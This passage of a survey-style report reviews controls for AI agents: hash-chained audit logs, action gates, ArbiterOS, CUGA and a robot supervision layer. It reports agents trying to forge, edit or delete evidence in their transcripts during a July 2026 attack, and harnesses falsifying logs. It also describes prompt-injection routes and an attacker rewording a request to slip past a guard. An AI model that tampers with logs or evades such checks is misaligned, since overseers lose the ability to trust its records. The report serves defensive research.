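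- **Rollback traceability.** Every action keeps a link to the records that justified it.

These overlap with Lin and colleagues' requirements, but they govern changes to the memory rather than its state at one moment. If the assistant merges a buyer's private note into a company-wide summary and labels the result as open to everyone, a search that returns the summary to anyone still obeys the recorded scope, but scope non-expansion would forbid the merge.

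Ding and colleagues turned the invariants into a test called the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. A pilot ran seven systems through nine scenarios involving events such as a restart, a revoked permission or a deletion request. The protocol checked whether systems performed 15 duties, such as recording a deletion, refusing a task whose permission had lapsed and logging a rollback. It also made 41 checks for things that must not happen, such as a deleted value reappearing.

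| System | Duties met, of 15 | Prohibited outcomes avoided, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Each of three stores of the original text | 7 | 40 |
| Store of extracted facts, modelled on mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| mem0 itself | 3 | 36 |

The system without memory shows why the protocol reports two scores. It never leaks anything, and it is useless.

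The three text stores retrieved their contents in different ways, and one put the entire history in the prompt, yet all three met seven duties. Poor search therefore can't explain the failures. Ding and colleagues attribute them to plain text having no dedicated fields for the current version of a permission or a list of deletions. Extracting facts made the problem worse because it discarded some of the structure in the original events.

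This explanation fits the results, but the pilot doesn't establish it. Ding and colleagues say they have not yet run the obvious test, which is to add those fields to a fact store and repeat the scenarios. The perfect score shows only that a program can meet the duties, because the program was built from the same rules as the test. The models that read the stores had at most 8 billion parameters, so a much stronger model might work out from the full history which permissions still hold.

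### Actions already taken in the world

Of the 27 works on rollback, some restore an agent's memory, some undo a task that stopped halfway, and some try to reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider this last operation the rarest. It matters most if the purchasing assistant has already paid the supplier, because restoring the assistant's memory from Monday doesn't recover the money.

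The best available remedy is often compensation, a second action that offsets the first. SagaLLM, a system for agents that plan together, adapts this method from databases by pairing plan steps with compensating steps. The assistant could cancel an order or ask for a refund. But a refund depends on the supplier's cooperation, and no second action can make someone forget an email they have read.

Restoring memory can cause new harm. Suppose the assistant pays an honest supplier on Tuesday, and on Thursday the company restores Monday's snapshot to remove the false claim about the packaging supplier. The assistant no longer remembers the payment, so it treats the invoice as unpaid and prepares another transfer. Ding and colleagues describe ACR-Fence, research on this danger. After a restoration, an agent tends to word a repeated request slightly differently, so the receiving service treats it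 as new. The agent may also reuse an approval it had already used up.

To prevent this, the system has to record irreversible actions where rollback can't change them. When the restored assistant tries to pay the invoice again, the program around it returns the recorded result of Tuesday's payment instead of sending another. Rollback as Lin and colleagues define it allows for such a record, because it restores the memory in use but leaves the history of operations unchanged.

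## Audit logs and what they can prove

The protected record that stops a restored assistant from paying an invoice twice is a small audit log. Companies also need logs to find out which memory led to a payment, which rule the governance layer checked and whether anyone approved the payment. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a log since a certain time, but not that the log was true or complete when the software wrote it.

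### What an entry should contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that records each action in eight fields. The table shows six of these fields for the purchasing assistant, from the day it saved the supplier's claim to the day the action gate stopped the payment.

| Field | Saving the note | Retrieving it six weeks later | Attempting the payment |
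|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Save "we approved the supplier" | Search memory for the supplier | Pay the supplier's invoice |
| Policy evaluation | Allowed | Allowed | Refused: payee not on the finance department's list |
| Human approval | None | None | None |
| Execution | Write to memory | Search of memory | Nothing ran |
| Effects | One new note | Note added to the prompt | No money moved |
| Context provenance | The supplier's web page | The saved note | The retrieved note and the forwarded invoice |

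One of the other two fields identifies the versions of the agent's code, tools and skills, and the other identifies any other agent that delegated the task. The purchasing assistant works alone, so its delegation field would be empty.

Intent and execution need separate fields because a gate can change an action before it runs. The approval field should record the approver's identity, the time and the wording of the request. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a manager agreed to a named payment or only clicked "continue". Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log. It varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. But Google recommends recording intermediate reasoning steps where feasible.

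Missing details can make an audit log entry useless. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard for agent identity that lists seven minimum audit fields. These fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The finance department couldn't use a payment entry without the payee to check whether the supplier was approved.

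Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search returned 79 entries, while a search of the policy field returned only that check. They wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with a plain text log, so a commercial audit product might do much better than 1 in 79.

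### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing the data even slightly gives an unrelated one. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

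*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *i* ∥ *e*ᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins items together. The purchasing assistant's three entries might form the chain below, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| *i* | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saved the note; source: supplier's web page | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Retrieved the note for the invoice request | 7c1e | b25a |
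| 3 | Refused the payment; payee not on the list | b25a | 40f9 |

Suppose someone with access to the log wants to hide where the note came from, and changes the source in entry 1 to "finance department":

1. The altered entry now hashes to 93d0, but the log still gives 7c1e. Anyone who recalculates the hash will notice.
2. The editor replaces 7c1e with 93d0. Entry 2 still gives 7c1e as the previous hash, so the chain breaks there.
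3. The editor recalculates entries 2 and 3 as well. Every link now matches, and the log ends in e6b8.

Nobody can detect the finished rewrite from the log alone, because the chain is identical to the one that would exist if the finance department had been the source. Detecting it requires a copy of the old final hash, 40f9, stored where the editor can't change it. Checking the log against that copy would reveal a change to any of the three entries, or the deletion of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two. The copy can't reveal changes to entries written after it was made.

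### Publishing the latest hash

Agent Flight Recorder makes its outside copies automatically. In the main tests, it collected entries in batches of 100. It hashed the entries in pairs, then hashed the results in pairs, and continued until one hash remained, the root *M*ₜ of batch *t*. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The system then linked the batches:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ∥ *R*ₜ₋₁)

It publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers so that no single party can easily change its history. The tree lets a company prove that an entry belongs to a batch by disclosing its record and about seven hashes, instead of all 100 entries.

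The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and added the protections one at a time. The table shows how often the system detected each kind of tampering.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Published roots as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
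| Keeping two conflicting histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry held its hash. These results follow from the properties of hashes, so they mostly confirm that the code works. The third column also overstates the protection the tree gives. The tree caught changes because the tester left its stored hashes alone, but someone able to rewrite the whole log could probably rebuild an unpublished tree too.

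Recording an entry typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for the plain log. The slowest 1 percent took about 30 milliseconds, because the system signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. At the assumed fees, publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With batches of 100 entries, an agent that acts once a second has up to 100 seconds of unprotected entries at any time. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

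Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A timestamping service can be simpler than a blockchain when both sides have agreed to trust it. A public blockchain is most useful in a dispute between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. The company with the purchasing assistant could probably just send its latest hash to its auditor every evening.

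### Erasing old content without breaking the chain

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) combines an action gate with a hash-chained log. The gate runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a hijacked agent can't edit the policy or the log. The gate verifies a signature on every message from a user, checks whether that user may make the proposed tool call, and logs the decision. An administrator could still rewrite the whole log. Keeping the latest hash elsewhere would expose the change, but Kodathala leaves that to the operator.

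In tests with eight attack scenarios, 14 of 15 language models attempted at least one dangerous call, and the gate blocked every attempt. In a separate banking test, the gate stopped seven calls that served the attacker but also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Kodathala notes that any fixed policy with the same list of payees would have stopped those seven calls.

A decision took between 0.006 and 0.030 milliseconds, including two encrypted database writes. That is surprisingly fast for writes that must reach a disk. The tests don't time logging separately from the rest of the decision.

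The system is designed to erase old content while leaving the record of each decision intact. Each row stores the text of the message or tool call in encrypted form, next to a hash of that text and the decision. The row's place in the chain depends on the hash and the decision, not on the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the software does three things:

1. It clears the encrypted text but keeps the row.
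2. It marks the row as redacted.
3. It adds a new row to the chain to record the redaction.

An auditor can still recalculate every link. If the company had used aiAuthZ, the auditor could confirm that the assistant saved a note on a certain day and that the policy allowed it, but could no longer read the note. This helps a company keep its audit history while respecting people's right to erasure.

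Kodathala describes the cleared text as unrecoverable, which is true of the live table but perhaps not of older copies. The software keeps its master key after clearing the ciphertext, so anyone with that key could read the text in an earlier backup. LinEra gives a stronger guarantee because it makes backup copies unreadable too. Someone could also use the remaining hash to confirm a guess at the text. For a five-digit door code, they could hash all 100,000 possibilities and find the match, though a longer message would be much harder to guess.

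The signatures have a weakness too, because the gateway holds a copy of each user's secret key and could forge a message from any user. The log can therefore show the company that an employee requested a payment, but it can't prove this to a court that distrusts the company. For cases where this matters, Kodathala suggests signatures made with a private key that only the user holds.

### A valid chain with an action missing

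If the purchasing assistant made a payment through a route the recorder didn't cover, the log would contain no entry for it. The three entries in the example would still form a valid chain, and the final hash would still match the auditor's copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system protects the events it records but does not guarantee that it records all of them.

Zhao argues that no one can check a company's claim about its agent until the company specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide it.

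Zhao's invented example is a firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The agent writes one log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. Four emails from March lead to different findings:

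- For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and attachment, so it met the policy.
- For another, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim.
- A third has no approval in the agent's log, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. The finding for this email is undecidable.
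- A fourth appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, although the agent's signatures and hash chain verify. People may also use the agent's email account, so the gateway can't show who sent it. This one is undecidable too.

The fourth email illustrates a general result. Suppose two possible histories would leave the auditor with the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The auditor has to give the same verdict in both cases, so any verdict except "undecidable" would be wrong in one of them. Such a pair always exists if the auditor has only records written by the agent and its operator. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent also sends a forbidden email and leaves it out of the log. The hashes still match, because they cover only what the agent wrote to the log.

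A single violation can disprove a claim that an agent complied with its rules, but proving the claim requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded. Records kept by another party can supply that evidence if every relevant action has to go through that party. Bank statements, for example, would show payments missing from the purchasing assistant's log, provided they cover every account it can use.

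Zhao assumes that the agent and its operator may omit actions but never invent them. This strengthens the impossibility result, because the logs fail even if neither fabricates anything. But it weakens the opposite result, that one recorded violation disproves the claim, because a fabricated entry could look like a violation.

### Comparing two records of the same run

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the harness, the software running an agent, writes false records. The harness passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. The researchers modified aider, an open-source coding assistant, and gave it a hash chain over its own log. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the modified aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

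That result was certain in advance, because the harness can write anything to the chain. The researchers also kept a second log, which they called a ledger, outside the harness. A proxy recorded every message to and from the model, while other software recorded every process started and every file changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Anything missing from the harness's log was an omission, and anything missing from the ledger was a fabrication or an altered entry. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

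Later tests were harder, because the researchers applied the comparison to one unfamiliar record at a time.

| Test | False records found | Accurate records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| New runs of five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses with another company's model, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

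The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes itself. In the second test, the researchers added some of them after reading the records, so the low figure of 1 is weak evidence. The third test doesn't have this problem.

Outside records also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs, though each log looked complete.

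Reading a log carefully is a less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second record. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of accurate ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 percent of altered logs but also 42 percent of accurate ones. Panels of three people flagged 37 percent of altered logs and 10 percent of accurate ones.

The ledger can also miss fabrications. Dai and colleagues made a harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the record of model traffic also contained the false result. They caught this in all 11 relevant runs because the ledger also contained the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. They then gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to write fabrications that would pass. Newly written text failed in 65 attempts, but sentences copied from elsewhere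 in the same log passed in all 35. A one-line change to the rules stopped this in a second round, though the new rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 accurate logs from one harness.

Whoever runs the ledger could also falsify it, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the third test. Every copy matched the ledger exactly.

They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three kept logs that only the framework wrote. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A second model gave the same result for 15 of the 16, but no person checked that part of the audit.

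Agents may have their own reasons to interfere with a log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the investigation into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which documented the agents' attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts. An outside hash would have revealed edits made after it was taken, but a compromised logging program could still have replaced an entry before hashing it.

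### What the law and official guidance require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The Act also requires organisations to retain records in certain cases. Brömme notes that providers of high-risk systems generally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident once they know of it. They would have to reconstruct the events from their logs in that time.

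Zhao explains that, after an amendment in July 2026, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. An assistant that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but one that buys packaging probably would not.

Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, and it doesn't require hash chains or other cryptographic protection. Standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao lists an international standard on AI logging and a European one that were both close to approval in September 2026. For now, a company could comply by keeping a log that only its own harness writes, the kind that failed in the aider test.

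Cyber security agencies have also issued advice. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and four agencies from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists accountability as one of five groups of risk, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for monitoring throughout an agent's task, which may include logging its actions and their outcomes. China's national computer emergency response team has recommended a complete operational log for OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Yue's email.

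A company that deploys an agent depends on the developer to log its tool calls, their arguments and their results, because nobody can later add details that the software never recorded. The company decides how to protect the log and who may read it. Users may need their own version. OpenAI has proposed a ledger that lets users check an agent's actions afterwards without approving every step.

### The privacy cost of full records

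The more a log can prove, the more private information it tends to hold. A complete record of the purchasing assistant's activity would include employees' messages, suppliers' bank details and every note the assistant retrieved, even those it had since deleted from its memory. An attacker who gained access to the log could therefore learn more than from the memory itself, and keeping a second record adds another copy to protect.

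Encryption can limit how much an auditor sees. Agent Flight Recorder gives each entry its own key, derived from a key for the whole batch. An auditor investigating three payments would receive three keys and couldn't read anything else. But if a court ordered the company to hand over the batch key, every entry in that batch would become readable. Deleting one entry's key isn't enough to erase that entry, because anyone with the batch key can derive the deleted key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying the keys would satisfy European data protection law.

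A company can also record less. Brömme proposes protecting high-impact events, such as payments and approvals, promptly and individually, while keeping routine messages locally and hashing them in batches. Zhao recommends limiting the second record to the fields needed to check the claim. If the claim is that the assistant paid only approved suppliers, the bank's record would need the payee, the amount and the date, but none of the conversation.

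These savings reduce what an investigation can discover. If the company kept only a hash of the supplier's note, it could verify a copy of the note but couldn't recover the text from the hash. The company would have to decide how much detail to keep when the assistant saved the note, which at that point looked like an ordinary line in a price comparison.

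## A whole layer around one agent: ArbiterOS, CUGA and governed robots

Action gates, memory labels and audit logs mostly come from separate projects, and a company that wants all of them has to fit them around the same agent. Some recent designs combine several of these checks in one layer. ArbiterOS treats the language model as an unreliable processor and runs it under an operating system. IBM's CUGA applies policies at five points in an agent's run, and a third design supervises a robot while it moves. All three leave the model's weights unchanged but require changes elsewhere in the agent. Another group of researchers argues that the rules belong inside the agent's reasoning.

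### ArbiterOS: a kernel over an unreliable processor

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Craft to Constitution*, compare an agent to a computer, with the language model as the processor, its context window as the working memory, and its tools as the peripherals. Unlike an ordinary processor, the model can return different results for the same input, so they put it under a kernel, the trusted core of an operating system. The kernel is deterministic code that controls whether each step the model proposes may start.

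The kernel needs each step's type because it does not evaluate how the model reasons. ArbiterOS sorts steps into five groups of instructions, which Xu and colleagues call cores.

| Core | What its instructions do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Use the model to write, plan or criticise its own work; the kernel trusts none of the output | `GENERATE`, `DECOMPOSE`, `REFLECT` |
| Memory | Load, select and shorten what is in the context | `LOAD`, `FILTER`, `COMPRESS` |
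| Execution | Act on the outside world | `TOOL_CALL` |
| Normative | Check outputs, apply constraints and start recovery plans | `VERIFY`, `CONSTRAIN`, `FALLBACK` |
| Metacognitive | Judge whether the agent is getting anywhere | `EVALUATE_PROGRESS` |

With types in place, a policy can require a `VERIFY` step between any `GENERATE` step and a high-stakes `TOOL_CALL`. If the purchasing assistant ran on ArbiterOS, the supplier's invoice would go through these steps:

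1. A `GENERATE` instruction asks the model to draft the payment. The instruction has a fixed output format, say a payee, an account and an amount, and the kernel rejects anything else.
2. Control returns to the kernel, as it does after every instruction. The kernel consults its own record of the run, which it keeps apart from the agent's memory, and finds that the last step was a `GENERATE`.
3. If the workflow goes straight to the payment, the kernel refuses. If the next step is a `VERIFY`, the kernel runs it, and the code looks up the payee on the finance department's list.
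4. The supplier is not on the list, so the check fails. The kernel switches to a `FALLBACK` plan, such as asking a manager, and the payment call never starts.

The format check in the first step would accept a false payee in a valid field, so the protection comes from the lookup. The policy guarantees that a check took place, but not that it was a good one. Xu and colleagues allow the check to be anything from formal logic to a second language model acting as judge, and a judge that read the assistant's false note could also approve the payment. They suggest a stricter check or a human review when the confidence score is low, for example below 0.8.

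They also apply this to compaction. After a `COMPRESS` step, a second model compares the summary with the original text, and the kernel pauses the agent for human review if the second model's confidence is low. This check might catch a summary that drops a condition like Yue's.

*From Craft to Constitution* is a proposal without an implementation. Its estimate that checking and logging would add 60 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond call is illustrative, not measured.

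### The prototype built on OpenClaw

Some of the same researchers then built one, Arbiter-K, which Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Craft to Kernel*. It is a prototype for the agent frameworks OpenClaw and NanoBot, and it converts their agents' existing tool calls into typed instructions. In one example, an agent proposes a command that reads a Linux system's password file and sends it to an outside server. Arbiter-K records the command as type "execute", with high confidentiality and low trustworthiness, and a policy blocks that combination. Like FORGE, it keeps a graph of which steps influenced which, and passes taint along it.

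In tests with hidden malicious instructions, the two frameworks' own guardrails stopped less than 9 percent of unsafe operations, while Arbiter-K stopped between 76 and 95 percent. The tests of the frameworks' own guardrails used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were old models by 2026. Wen and colleagues also report an absolute gain of 92.79 percent, but this can only describe their best results, because a system that stops 76 percent of unsafe operations can't have gained more than 76 points. On NanoBot, Arbiter-K wrongly stopped fewer than 6 percent of harmless operations.

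The kernel, which its designers call deterministic, therefore still let through between one in twenty and one in four unsafe operations. It applies its policy the same way every time, but something must first work out what a command does and label it correctly. Tether's designers had the same difficulty with hard links.

### One request through CUGA's five checkpoints

CUGA is an open-source agent from IBM for office tasks that involve several programs. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, add a policy system to it. Most policies have a trigger, such as a keyword or a similarity in meaning to a sample request, that determines when they apply. In the demonstration, a health insurance customer asks the agent to "find primary care doctors near me". The request meets the checkpoints in this order:

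1. Intent Guard examines the request before the agent's model receives it, and ends the run if the request matches a forbidden one. A search for doctors should pass.
2. Playbook inserts step-by-step instructions into the model's prompt. The agent is to look up the customer's insurance, translate "primary care" into the insurer's internal code (25), and then search.
3. Tool Guide adds a warning to the search tool's description that results come in pages. The agent makes several calls and collects 14 doctors, all within the customer's insurance network.
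4. Tool Approval scans the code that the agent has written, before it runs, for tools that need a person's permission. A company would have little reason to put a search tool on that list.
5. Output Formatter can impose a fixed layout on the answer, such as the table of doctors that the customer sees.

In a second demonstration, on safety, a user asks the agent to "delete every contact in CRM", the company's customer database, and Intent Guard ends the run. Shlomov and colleagues then suppose that an attacker rewords the request and gets past the guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval holds the code until a person confirms it. Tool Approval is harder to evade by rewording because it checks the tool the agent is about to use, regardless of how the user phrased the request.

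Playbook and Tool Guide only add text that the model may or may not follow, so neither can block an action. Shlomov and colleagues criticise other prompt-based systems for the same weakness. None of the five checkpoints covers what the agent stores or retrieves. If the purchasing assistant used CUGA, the supplier's false claim would enter its memory unchecked, and the first real obstacle would be Tool Approval on the payment.

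The evaluation measured how many tasks the agent completed correctly. OAK has 27 customer-service tasks from health insurance, and BPO has 26 back-office tasks.

| Model | OAK, no policies | OAK, with policies | BPO, no policies | BPO, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 49.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 50.0% | 68.5% |

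These large gains are in competence. In a further test on BPO, success with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 46.2 percent without policies to 71.8 percent with two and 78.2 percent with five. The policies that produced the improvements told the agent which questions it couldn't answer, which data services were unreliable, and when a summary figure would be wrong. Each addressed a fault the agent had shown on these same tasks, so the benefit may be smaller on tasks that nobody has studied. The success rates don't measure how often Intent Guard or Tool Approval would stop an attack.

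### Supervising a robot while it moves

Unlike a payment, a robot's movement takes time, and a person can walk into its path after a gate has approved it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a layer that keeps checking until the movement ends. The robot's planner can only request a "capability", such as grasping an object, and can't send commands to the motors. Each capability comes with a list of its inputs, required permissions, risk level and method of undoing it.

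They give the example of a robot fetching an object from a workspace it shares with people, which involves all six components:

1. Capability Admission checks that the robot may use its grasping capability in this environment.
2. Policy Guard checks the particular request. It can allow, refuse, escalate or change it, and here it lowers the force and speed because people are nearby.
3. Execution Watcher follows the sensors during the movement and detects a person coming close. The layer pauses the arm.
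4. Human Override Interface passes the decision to a supervisor, and the arm resumes once the area is clear.
5. Recovery and Rollback Manager moves the arm to a safe position if the object starts to slip.
6. Audit and Telemetry Layer records the request, the change to it, the pause and any recovery.

Compared with Arkin's governor, which judged an attack before it began, the main additions are the watcher and the recovery manager. Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials of each method on each task. They compared it with a robot that had no checks, one with safety checks built into each capability, and their own version of AutoRT, a system that screens tasks only before they start.

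| Method | Unauthorised requests stopped | Violations detected during movement | Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely | Failures recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Checks inside each capability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style screening | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Qin and colleagues' layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

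The 61.3 percent is weak evidence of how well a real watcher would work. The simulated watcher detected each violation with a probability that the researchers had set, at 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent depending on the environment, and did not have to interpret sensor data. Those settings average 60 percent. AutoRT-style screening has no watcher, so it could only score zero. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the concern about circularity and respond by varying the setting from 0 to 100 percent, but that mainly confirms that detection rises with the setting.

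The watcher detected people coming too close in only 24.8 percent of cases, the lowest rate for any hazard. It responds to people only under the profile for shared spaces, one of four equally likely environments, so the figure is about what one would expect if it caught nearly every intrusion under that profile and none under the others. Choosing a profile for a real robot is therefore a safety decision, because the watcher will not react if a technician walks up to a robot running under a different one.

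Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing through the layer. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands from nowhere else, which is Anderson's requirement that the system invoke the checker every time. On a physical robot, engineers would have to ensure this by closing every other route to the motors. Requests that pass through the layer aren't necessarily safe either, since it let through 17 of 507 unauthorised requests in one set of 1,000 trials.

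### What a layer needs from the agent it wraps

All of these designs leave the model's weights alone, but an agent consists of more than its weights.

| Design | What someone has to change or supply | Whether it covers memory |
|---|---|---|
| ArbiterOS | A workflow made of typed instructions, which the kernel runs | Yes, on paper |
| Arbiter-K | Small changes to the agent framework, and a parser for its tool calls | The design includes memory instructions, but the headline results count unsafe operations |
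| CUGA's policies | Text added to prompts and tool descriptions | No |
| Qin and colleagues' layer | A description of every capability, and a single route to the motors | No; memory belongs to the planner |

Of these systems, ArbiterOS changes the agent the most. Xu and colleagues say that developers can wrap an existing agent with few code changes, but this only gives them a log. Protection begins when they add `VERIFY` and `FALLBACK` steps to the workflow. The kernel then runs the workflow and takes over the cycle by which the agent chooses its next action. Because that cycle is part of the agent's cognitive architecture, the result is closer to a new architecture containing the old model than to a layer around the old architecture.

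Every layer also needs the agent to propose actions in a form it can recognise, which for most language-model agents is a tool call. Some robots, such as those running Google's RT-2, use a single trained model to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, so the layer has no named action to refuse. Qin and colleagues suggest that a layer could limit the arm's speed or reach instead, or that designers could have a planner call separate learned skills, which would mean redesigning the robot.

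Memory is harder to cover because an agent may have several ways to write it. ArbiterOS can check a `COMPRESS` step only if the agent's compaction runs through that instruction. If a framework summarises its context with its own code, someone has to find that code and redirect it through ArbiterOS. The same applies to memory files that the agent can edit from a command line.

The agent must also respond sensibly when the layer refuses an action, and the airline tests of FORGE suggest that some models do this better than others. Arbiter-K returns information about the violation so the agent can correct its course. Wen and colleagues prefer this to ending the session, because in one set of failed runs the attack took hold at the third step on average, after the agent had already done useful work. Policy Guard can avoid some refusals by slowing a movement, although a planner that doesn't know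 about the change might misjudge when the arm will be free. If the layer itself crashes, Qin and colleagues' design stops all the robot's actions, which they admit could cause failures in time-critical work.

### The argument for governing from inside

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that outside enforcement is the wrong model. They draw on research into why people obey rules. Employees who comply only because of surveillance and penalties tend to stop when nobody is watching, while those who have internalised the rules also apply them in situations nobody foresaw. They conclude that an agent should reason about its rules before it acts, as a conscientious employee would.

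Their system inserts the relevant rules into the model's prompt before each call. The rules apply at four levels: all agents, one workflow, one agent, and temporary circumstances such as a supply disruption. When rules conflict, the more general one takes precedence. The prompt requires the model to name its intended action, compare it in writing with the rules, and then proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person. Each rule should come with its reason, because people follow rules more consistently when they understand them.

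They tested this on Flowr, a system of four agents that orders stock for supermarkets. They ran four situations ten times each, with varied wording. The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, and the reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

One of the two errors involved a $45,000 order. The rules required human approval above $10,000, but the agent escalated the order in only nine of ten runs. Bandara and colleagues report an escalation precision of 100 percent, which means every escalation was justified, but precision doesn't count missed escalations. An action gate that compared the amount with $10,000 would have escalated the order in all ten runs.

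Bandara and colleagues claim that reasoning produces "more consistent, explainable, and robust compliance" than outside enforcement, but they did not test an outside check on the same tasks. Their evidence that the agents can apply rules to new situations is also weak. When a manipulated request led an agent to consider contacting an unverified supplier, it usually chose a verified one instead. They credit this to the agent's grasp of the rule's purpose, but the rule already limited agents to suppliers in the verified registry, so looking up the supplier there would have given the same answer.

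The comparison with employees has limits, as Bandara and colleagues partly concede. People absorb an organisation's rules over years, while a language model reads them afresh from its prompt each time, so the research on internalised rules may not apply to it. In Chen's experiments, models often broke a spending limit once a summary had left it out, which suggests that a model can internalise a company's own rules only weakly.

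The research also concerns what people do when nobody is checking, but a gate checks every payment. Companies don't rely on internalised rules for large payments, and may require a second signature even when they trust an employee completely.

Xu and colleagues defend separation with a different comparison, arguing that a brilliant lawyer can draft a contract but should not also judge a dispute over it. Separation matters most when something has misled the model. The purchasing assistant would review its payment with the supplier's false note still in its context, so it could approve the payment even after careful reasoning. A check against the finance department's list would still stop the payment.

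Bandara and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that their agents' decisions can vary between runs and that hidden instructions could persuade an agent to justify a forbidden action. For applications that need certainty, they recommend adding a deterministic layer as a second safeguard.

Reasoning is still useful for things a gate can't check. When the purchasing assistant only recommends a supplier, it may help to have the model check who made the claim about approval. An agent that reasons about its rules first should also propose fewer forbidden actions. For the $45,000 order, the model could assess whether the supermarket needs that much stock, but the gate should check whether the amount exceeds $10,000.

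## Human approval and the cost of asking

When an action gate escalates a $45,000 order, the person reviewing it may click "approve" without reading the details. Much of the evidence on how people handle such requests comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. Every request for permission interrupts the developer, but an agent that never asks can delete a project before anyone notices.

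### Five ways to divide the decisions

| Option | What the person decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whether this command or file change may run | The requests are so frequent that the person stops reading them |
| Approve a plan | Whether the agent's intended steps make sense, before it starts | The plan may not mention the command that does the damage |
| Allow a class of actions | Whether all commands of one kind may run from now on | The class may be much wider than it looks |
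| Let a model review | Usually nothing, because a second model allows or blocks each action | The model may misjudge what the user wanted |
| Confine the agent | Which files and networks the agent can reach | The limits may block ordinary work, and they don't protect what is inside them |

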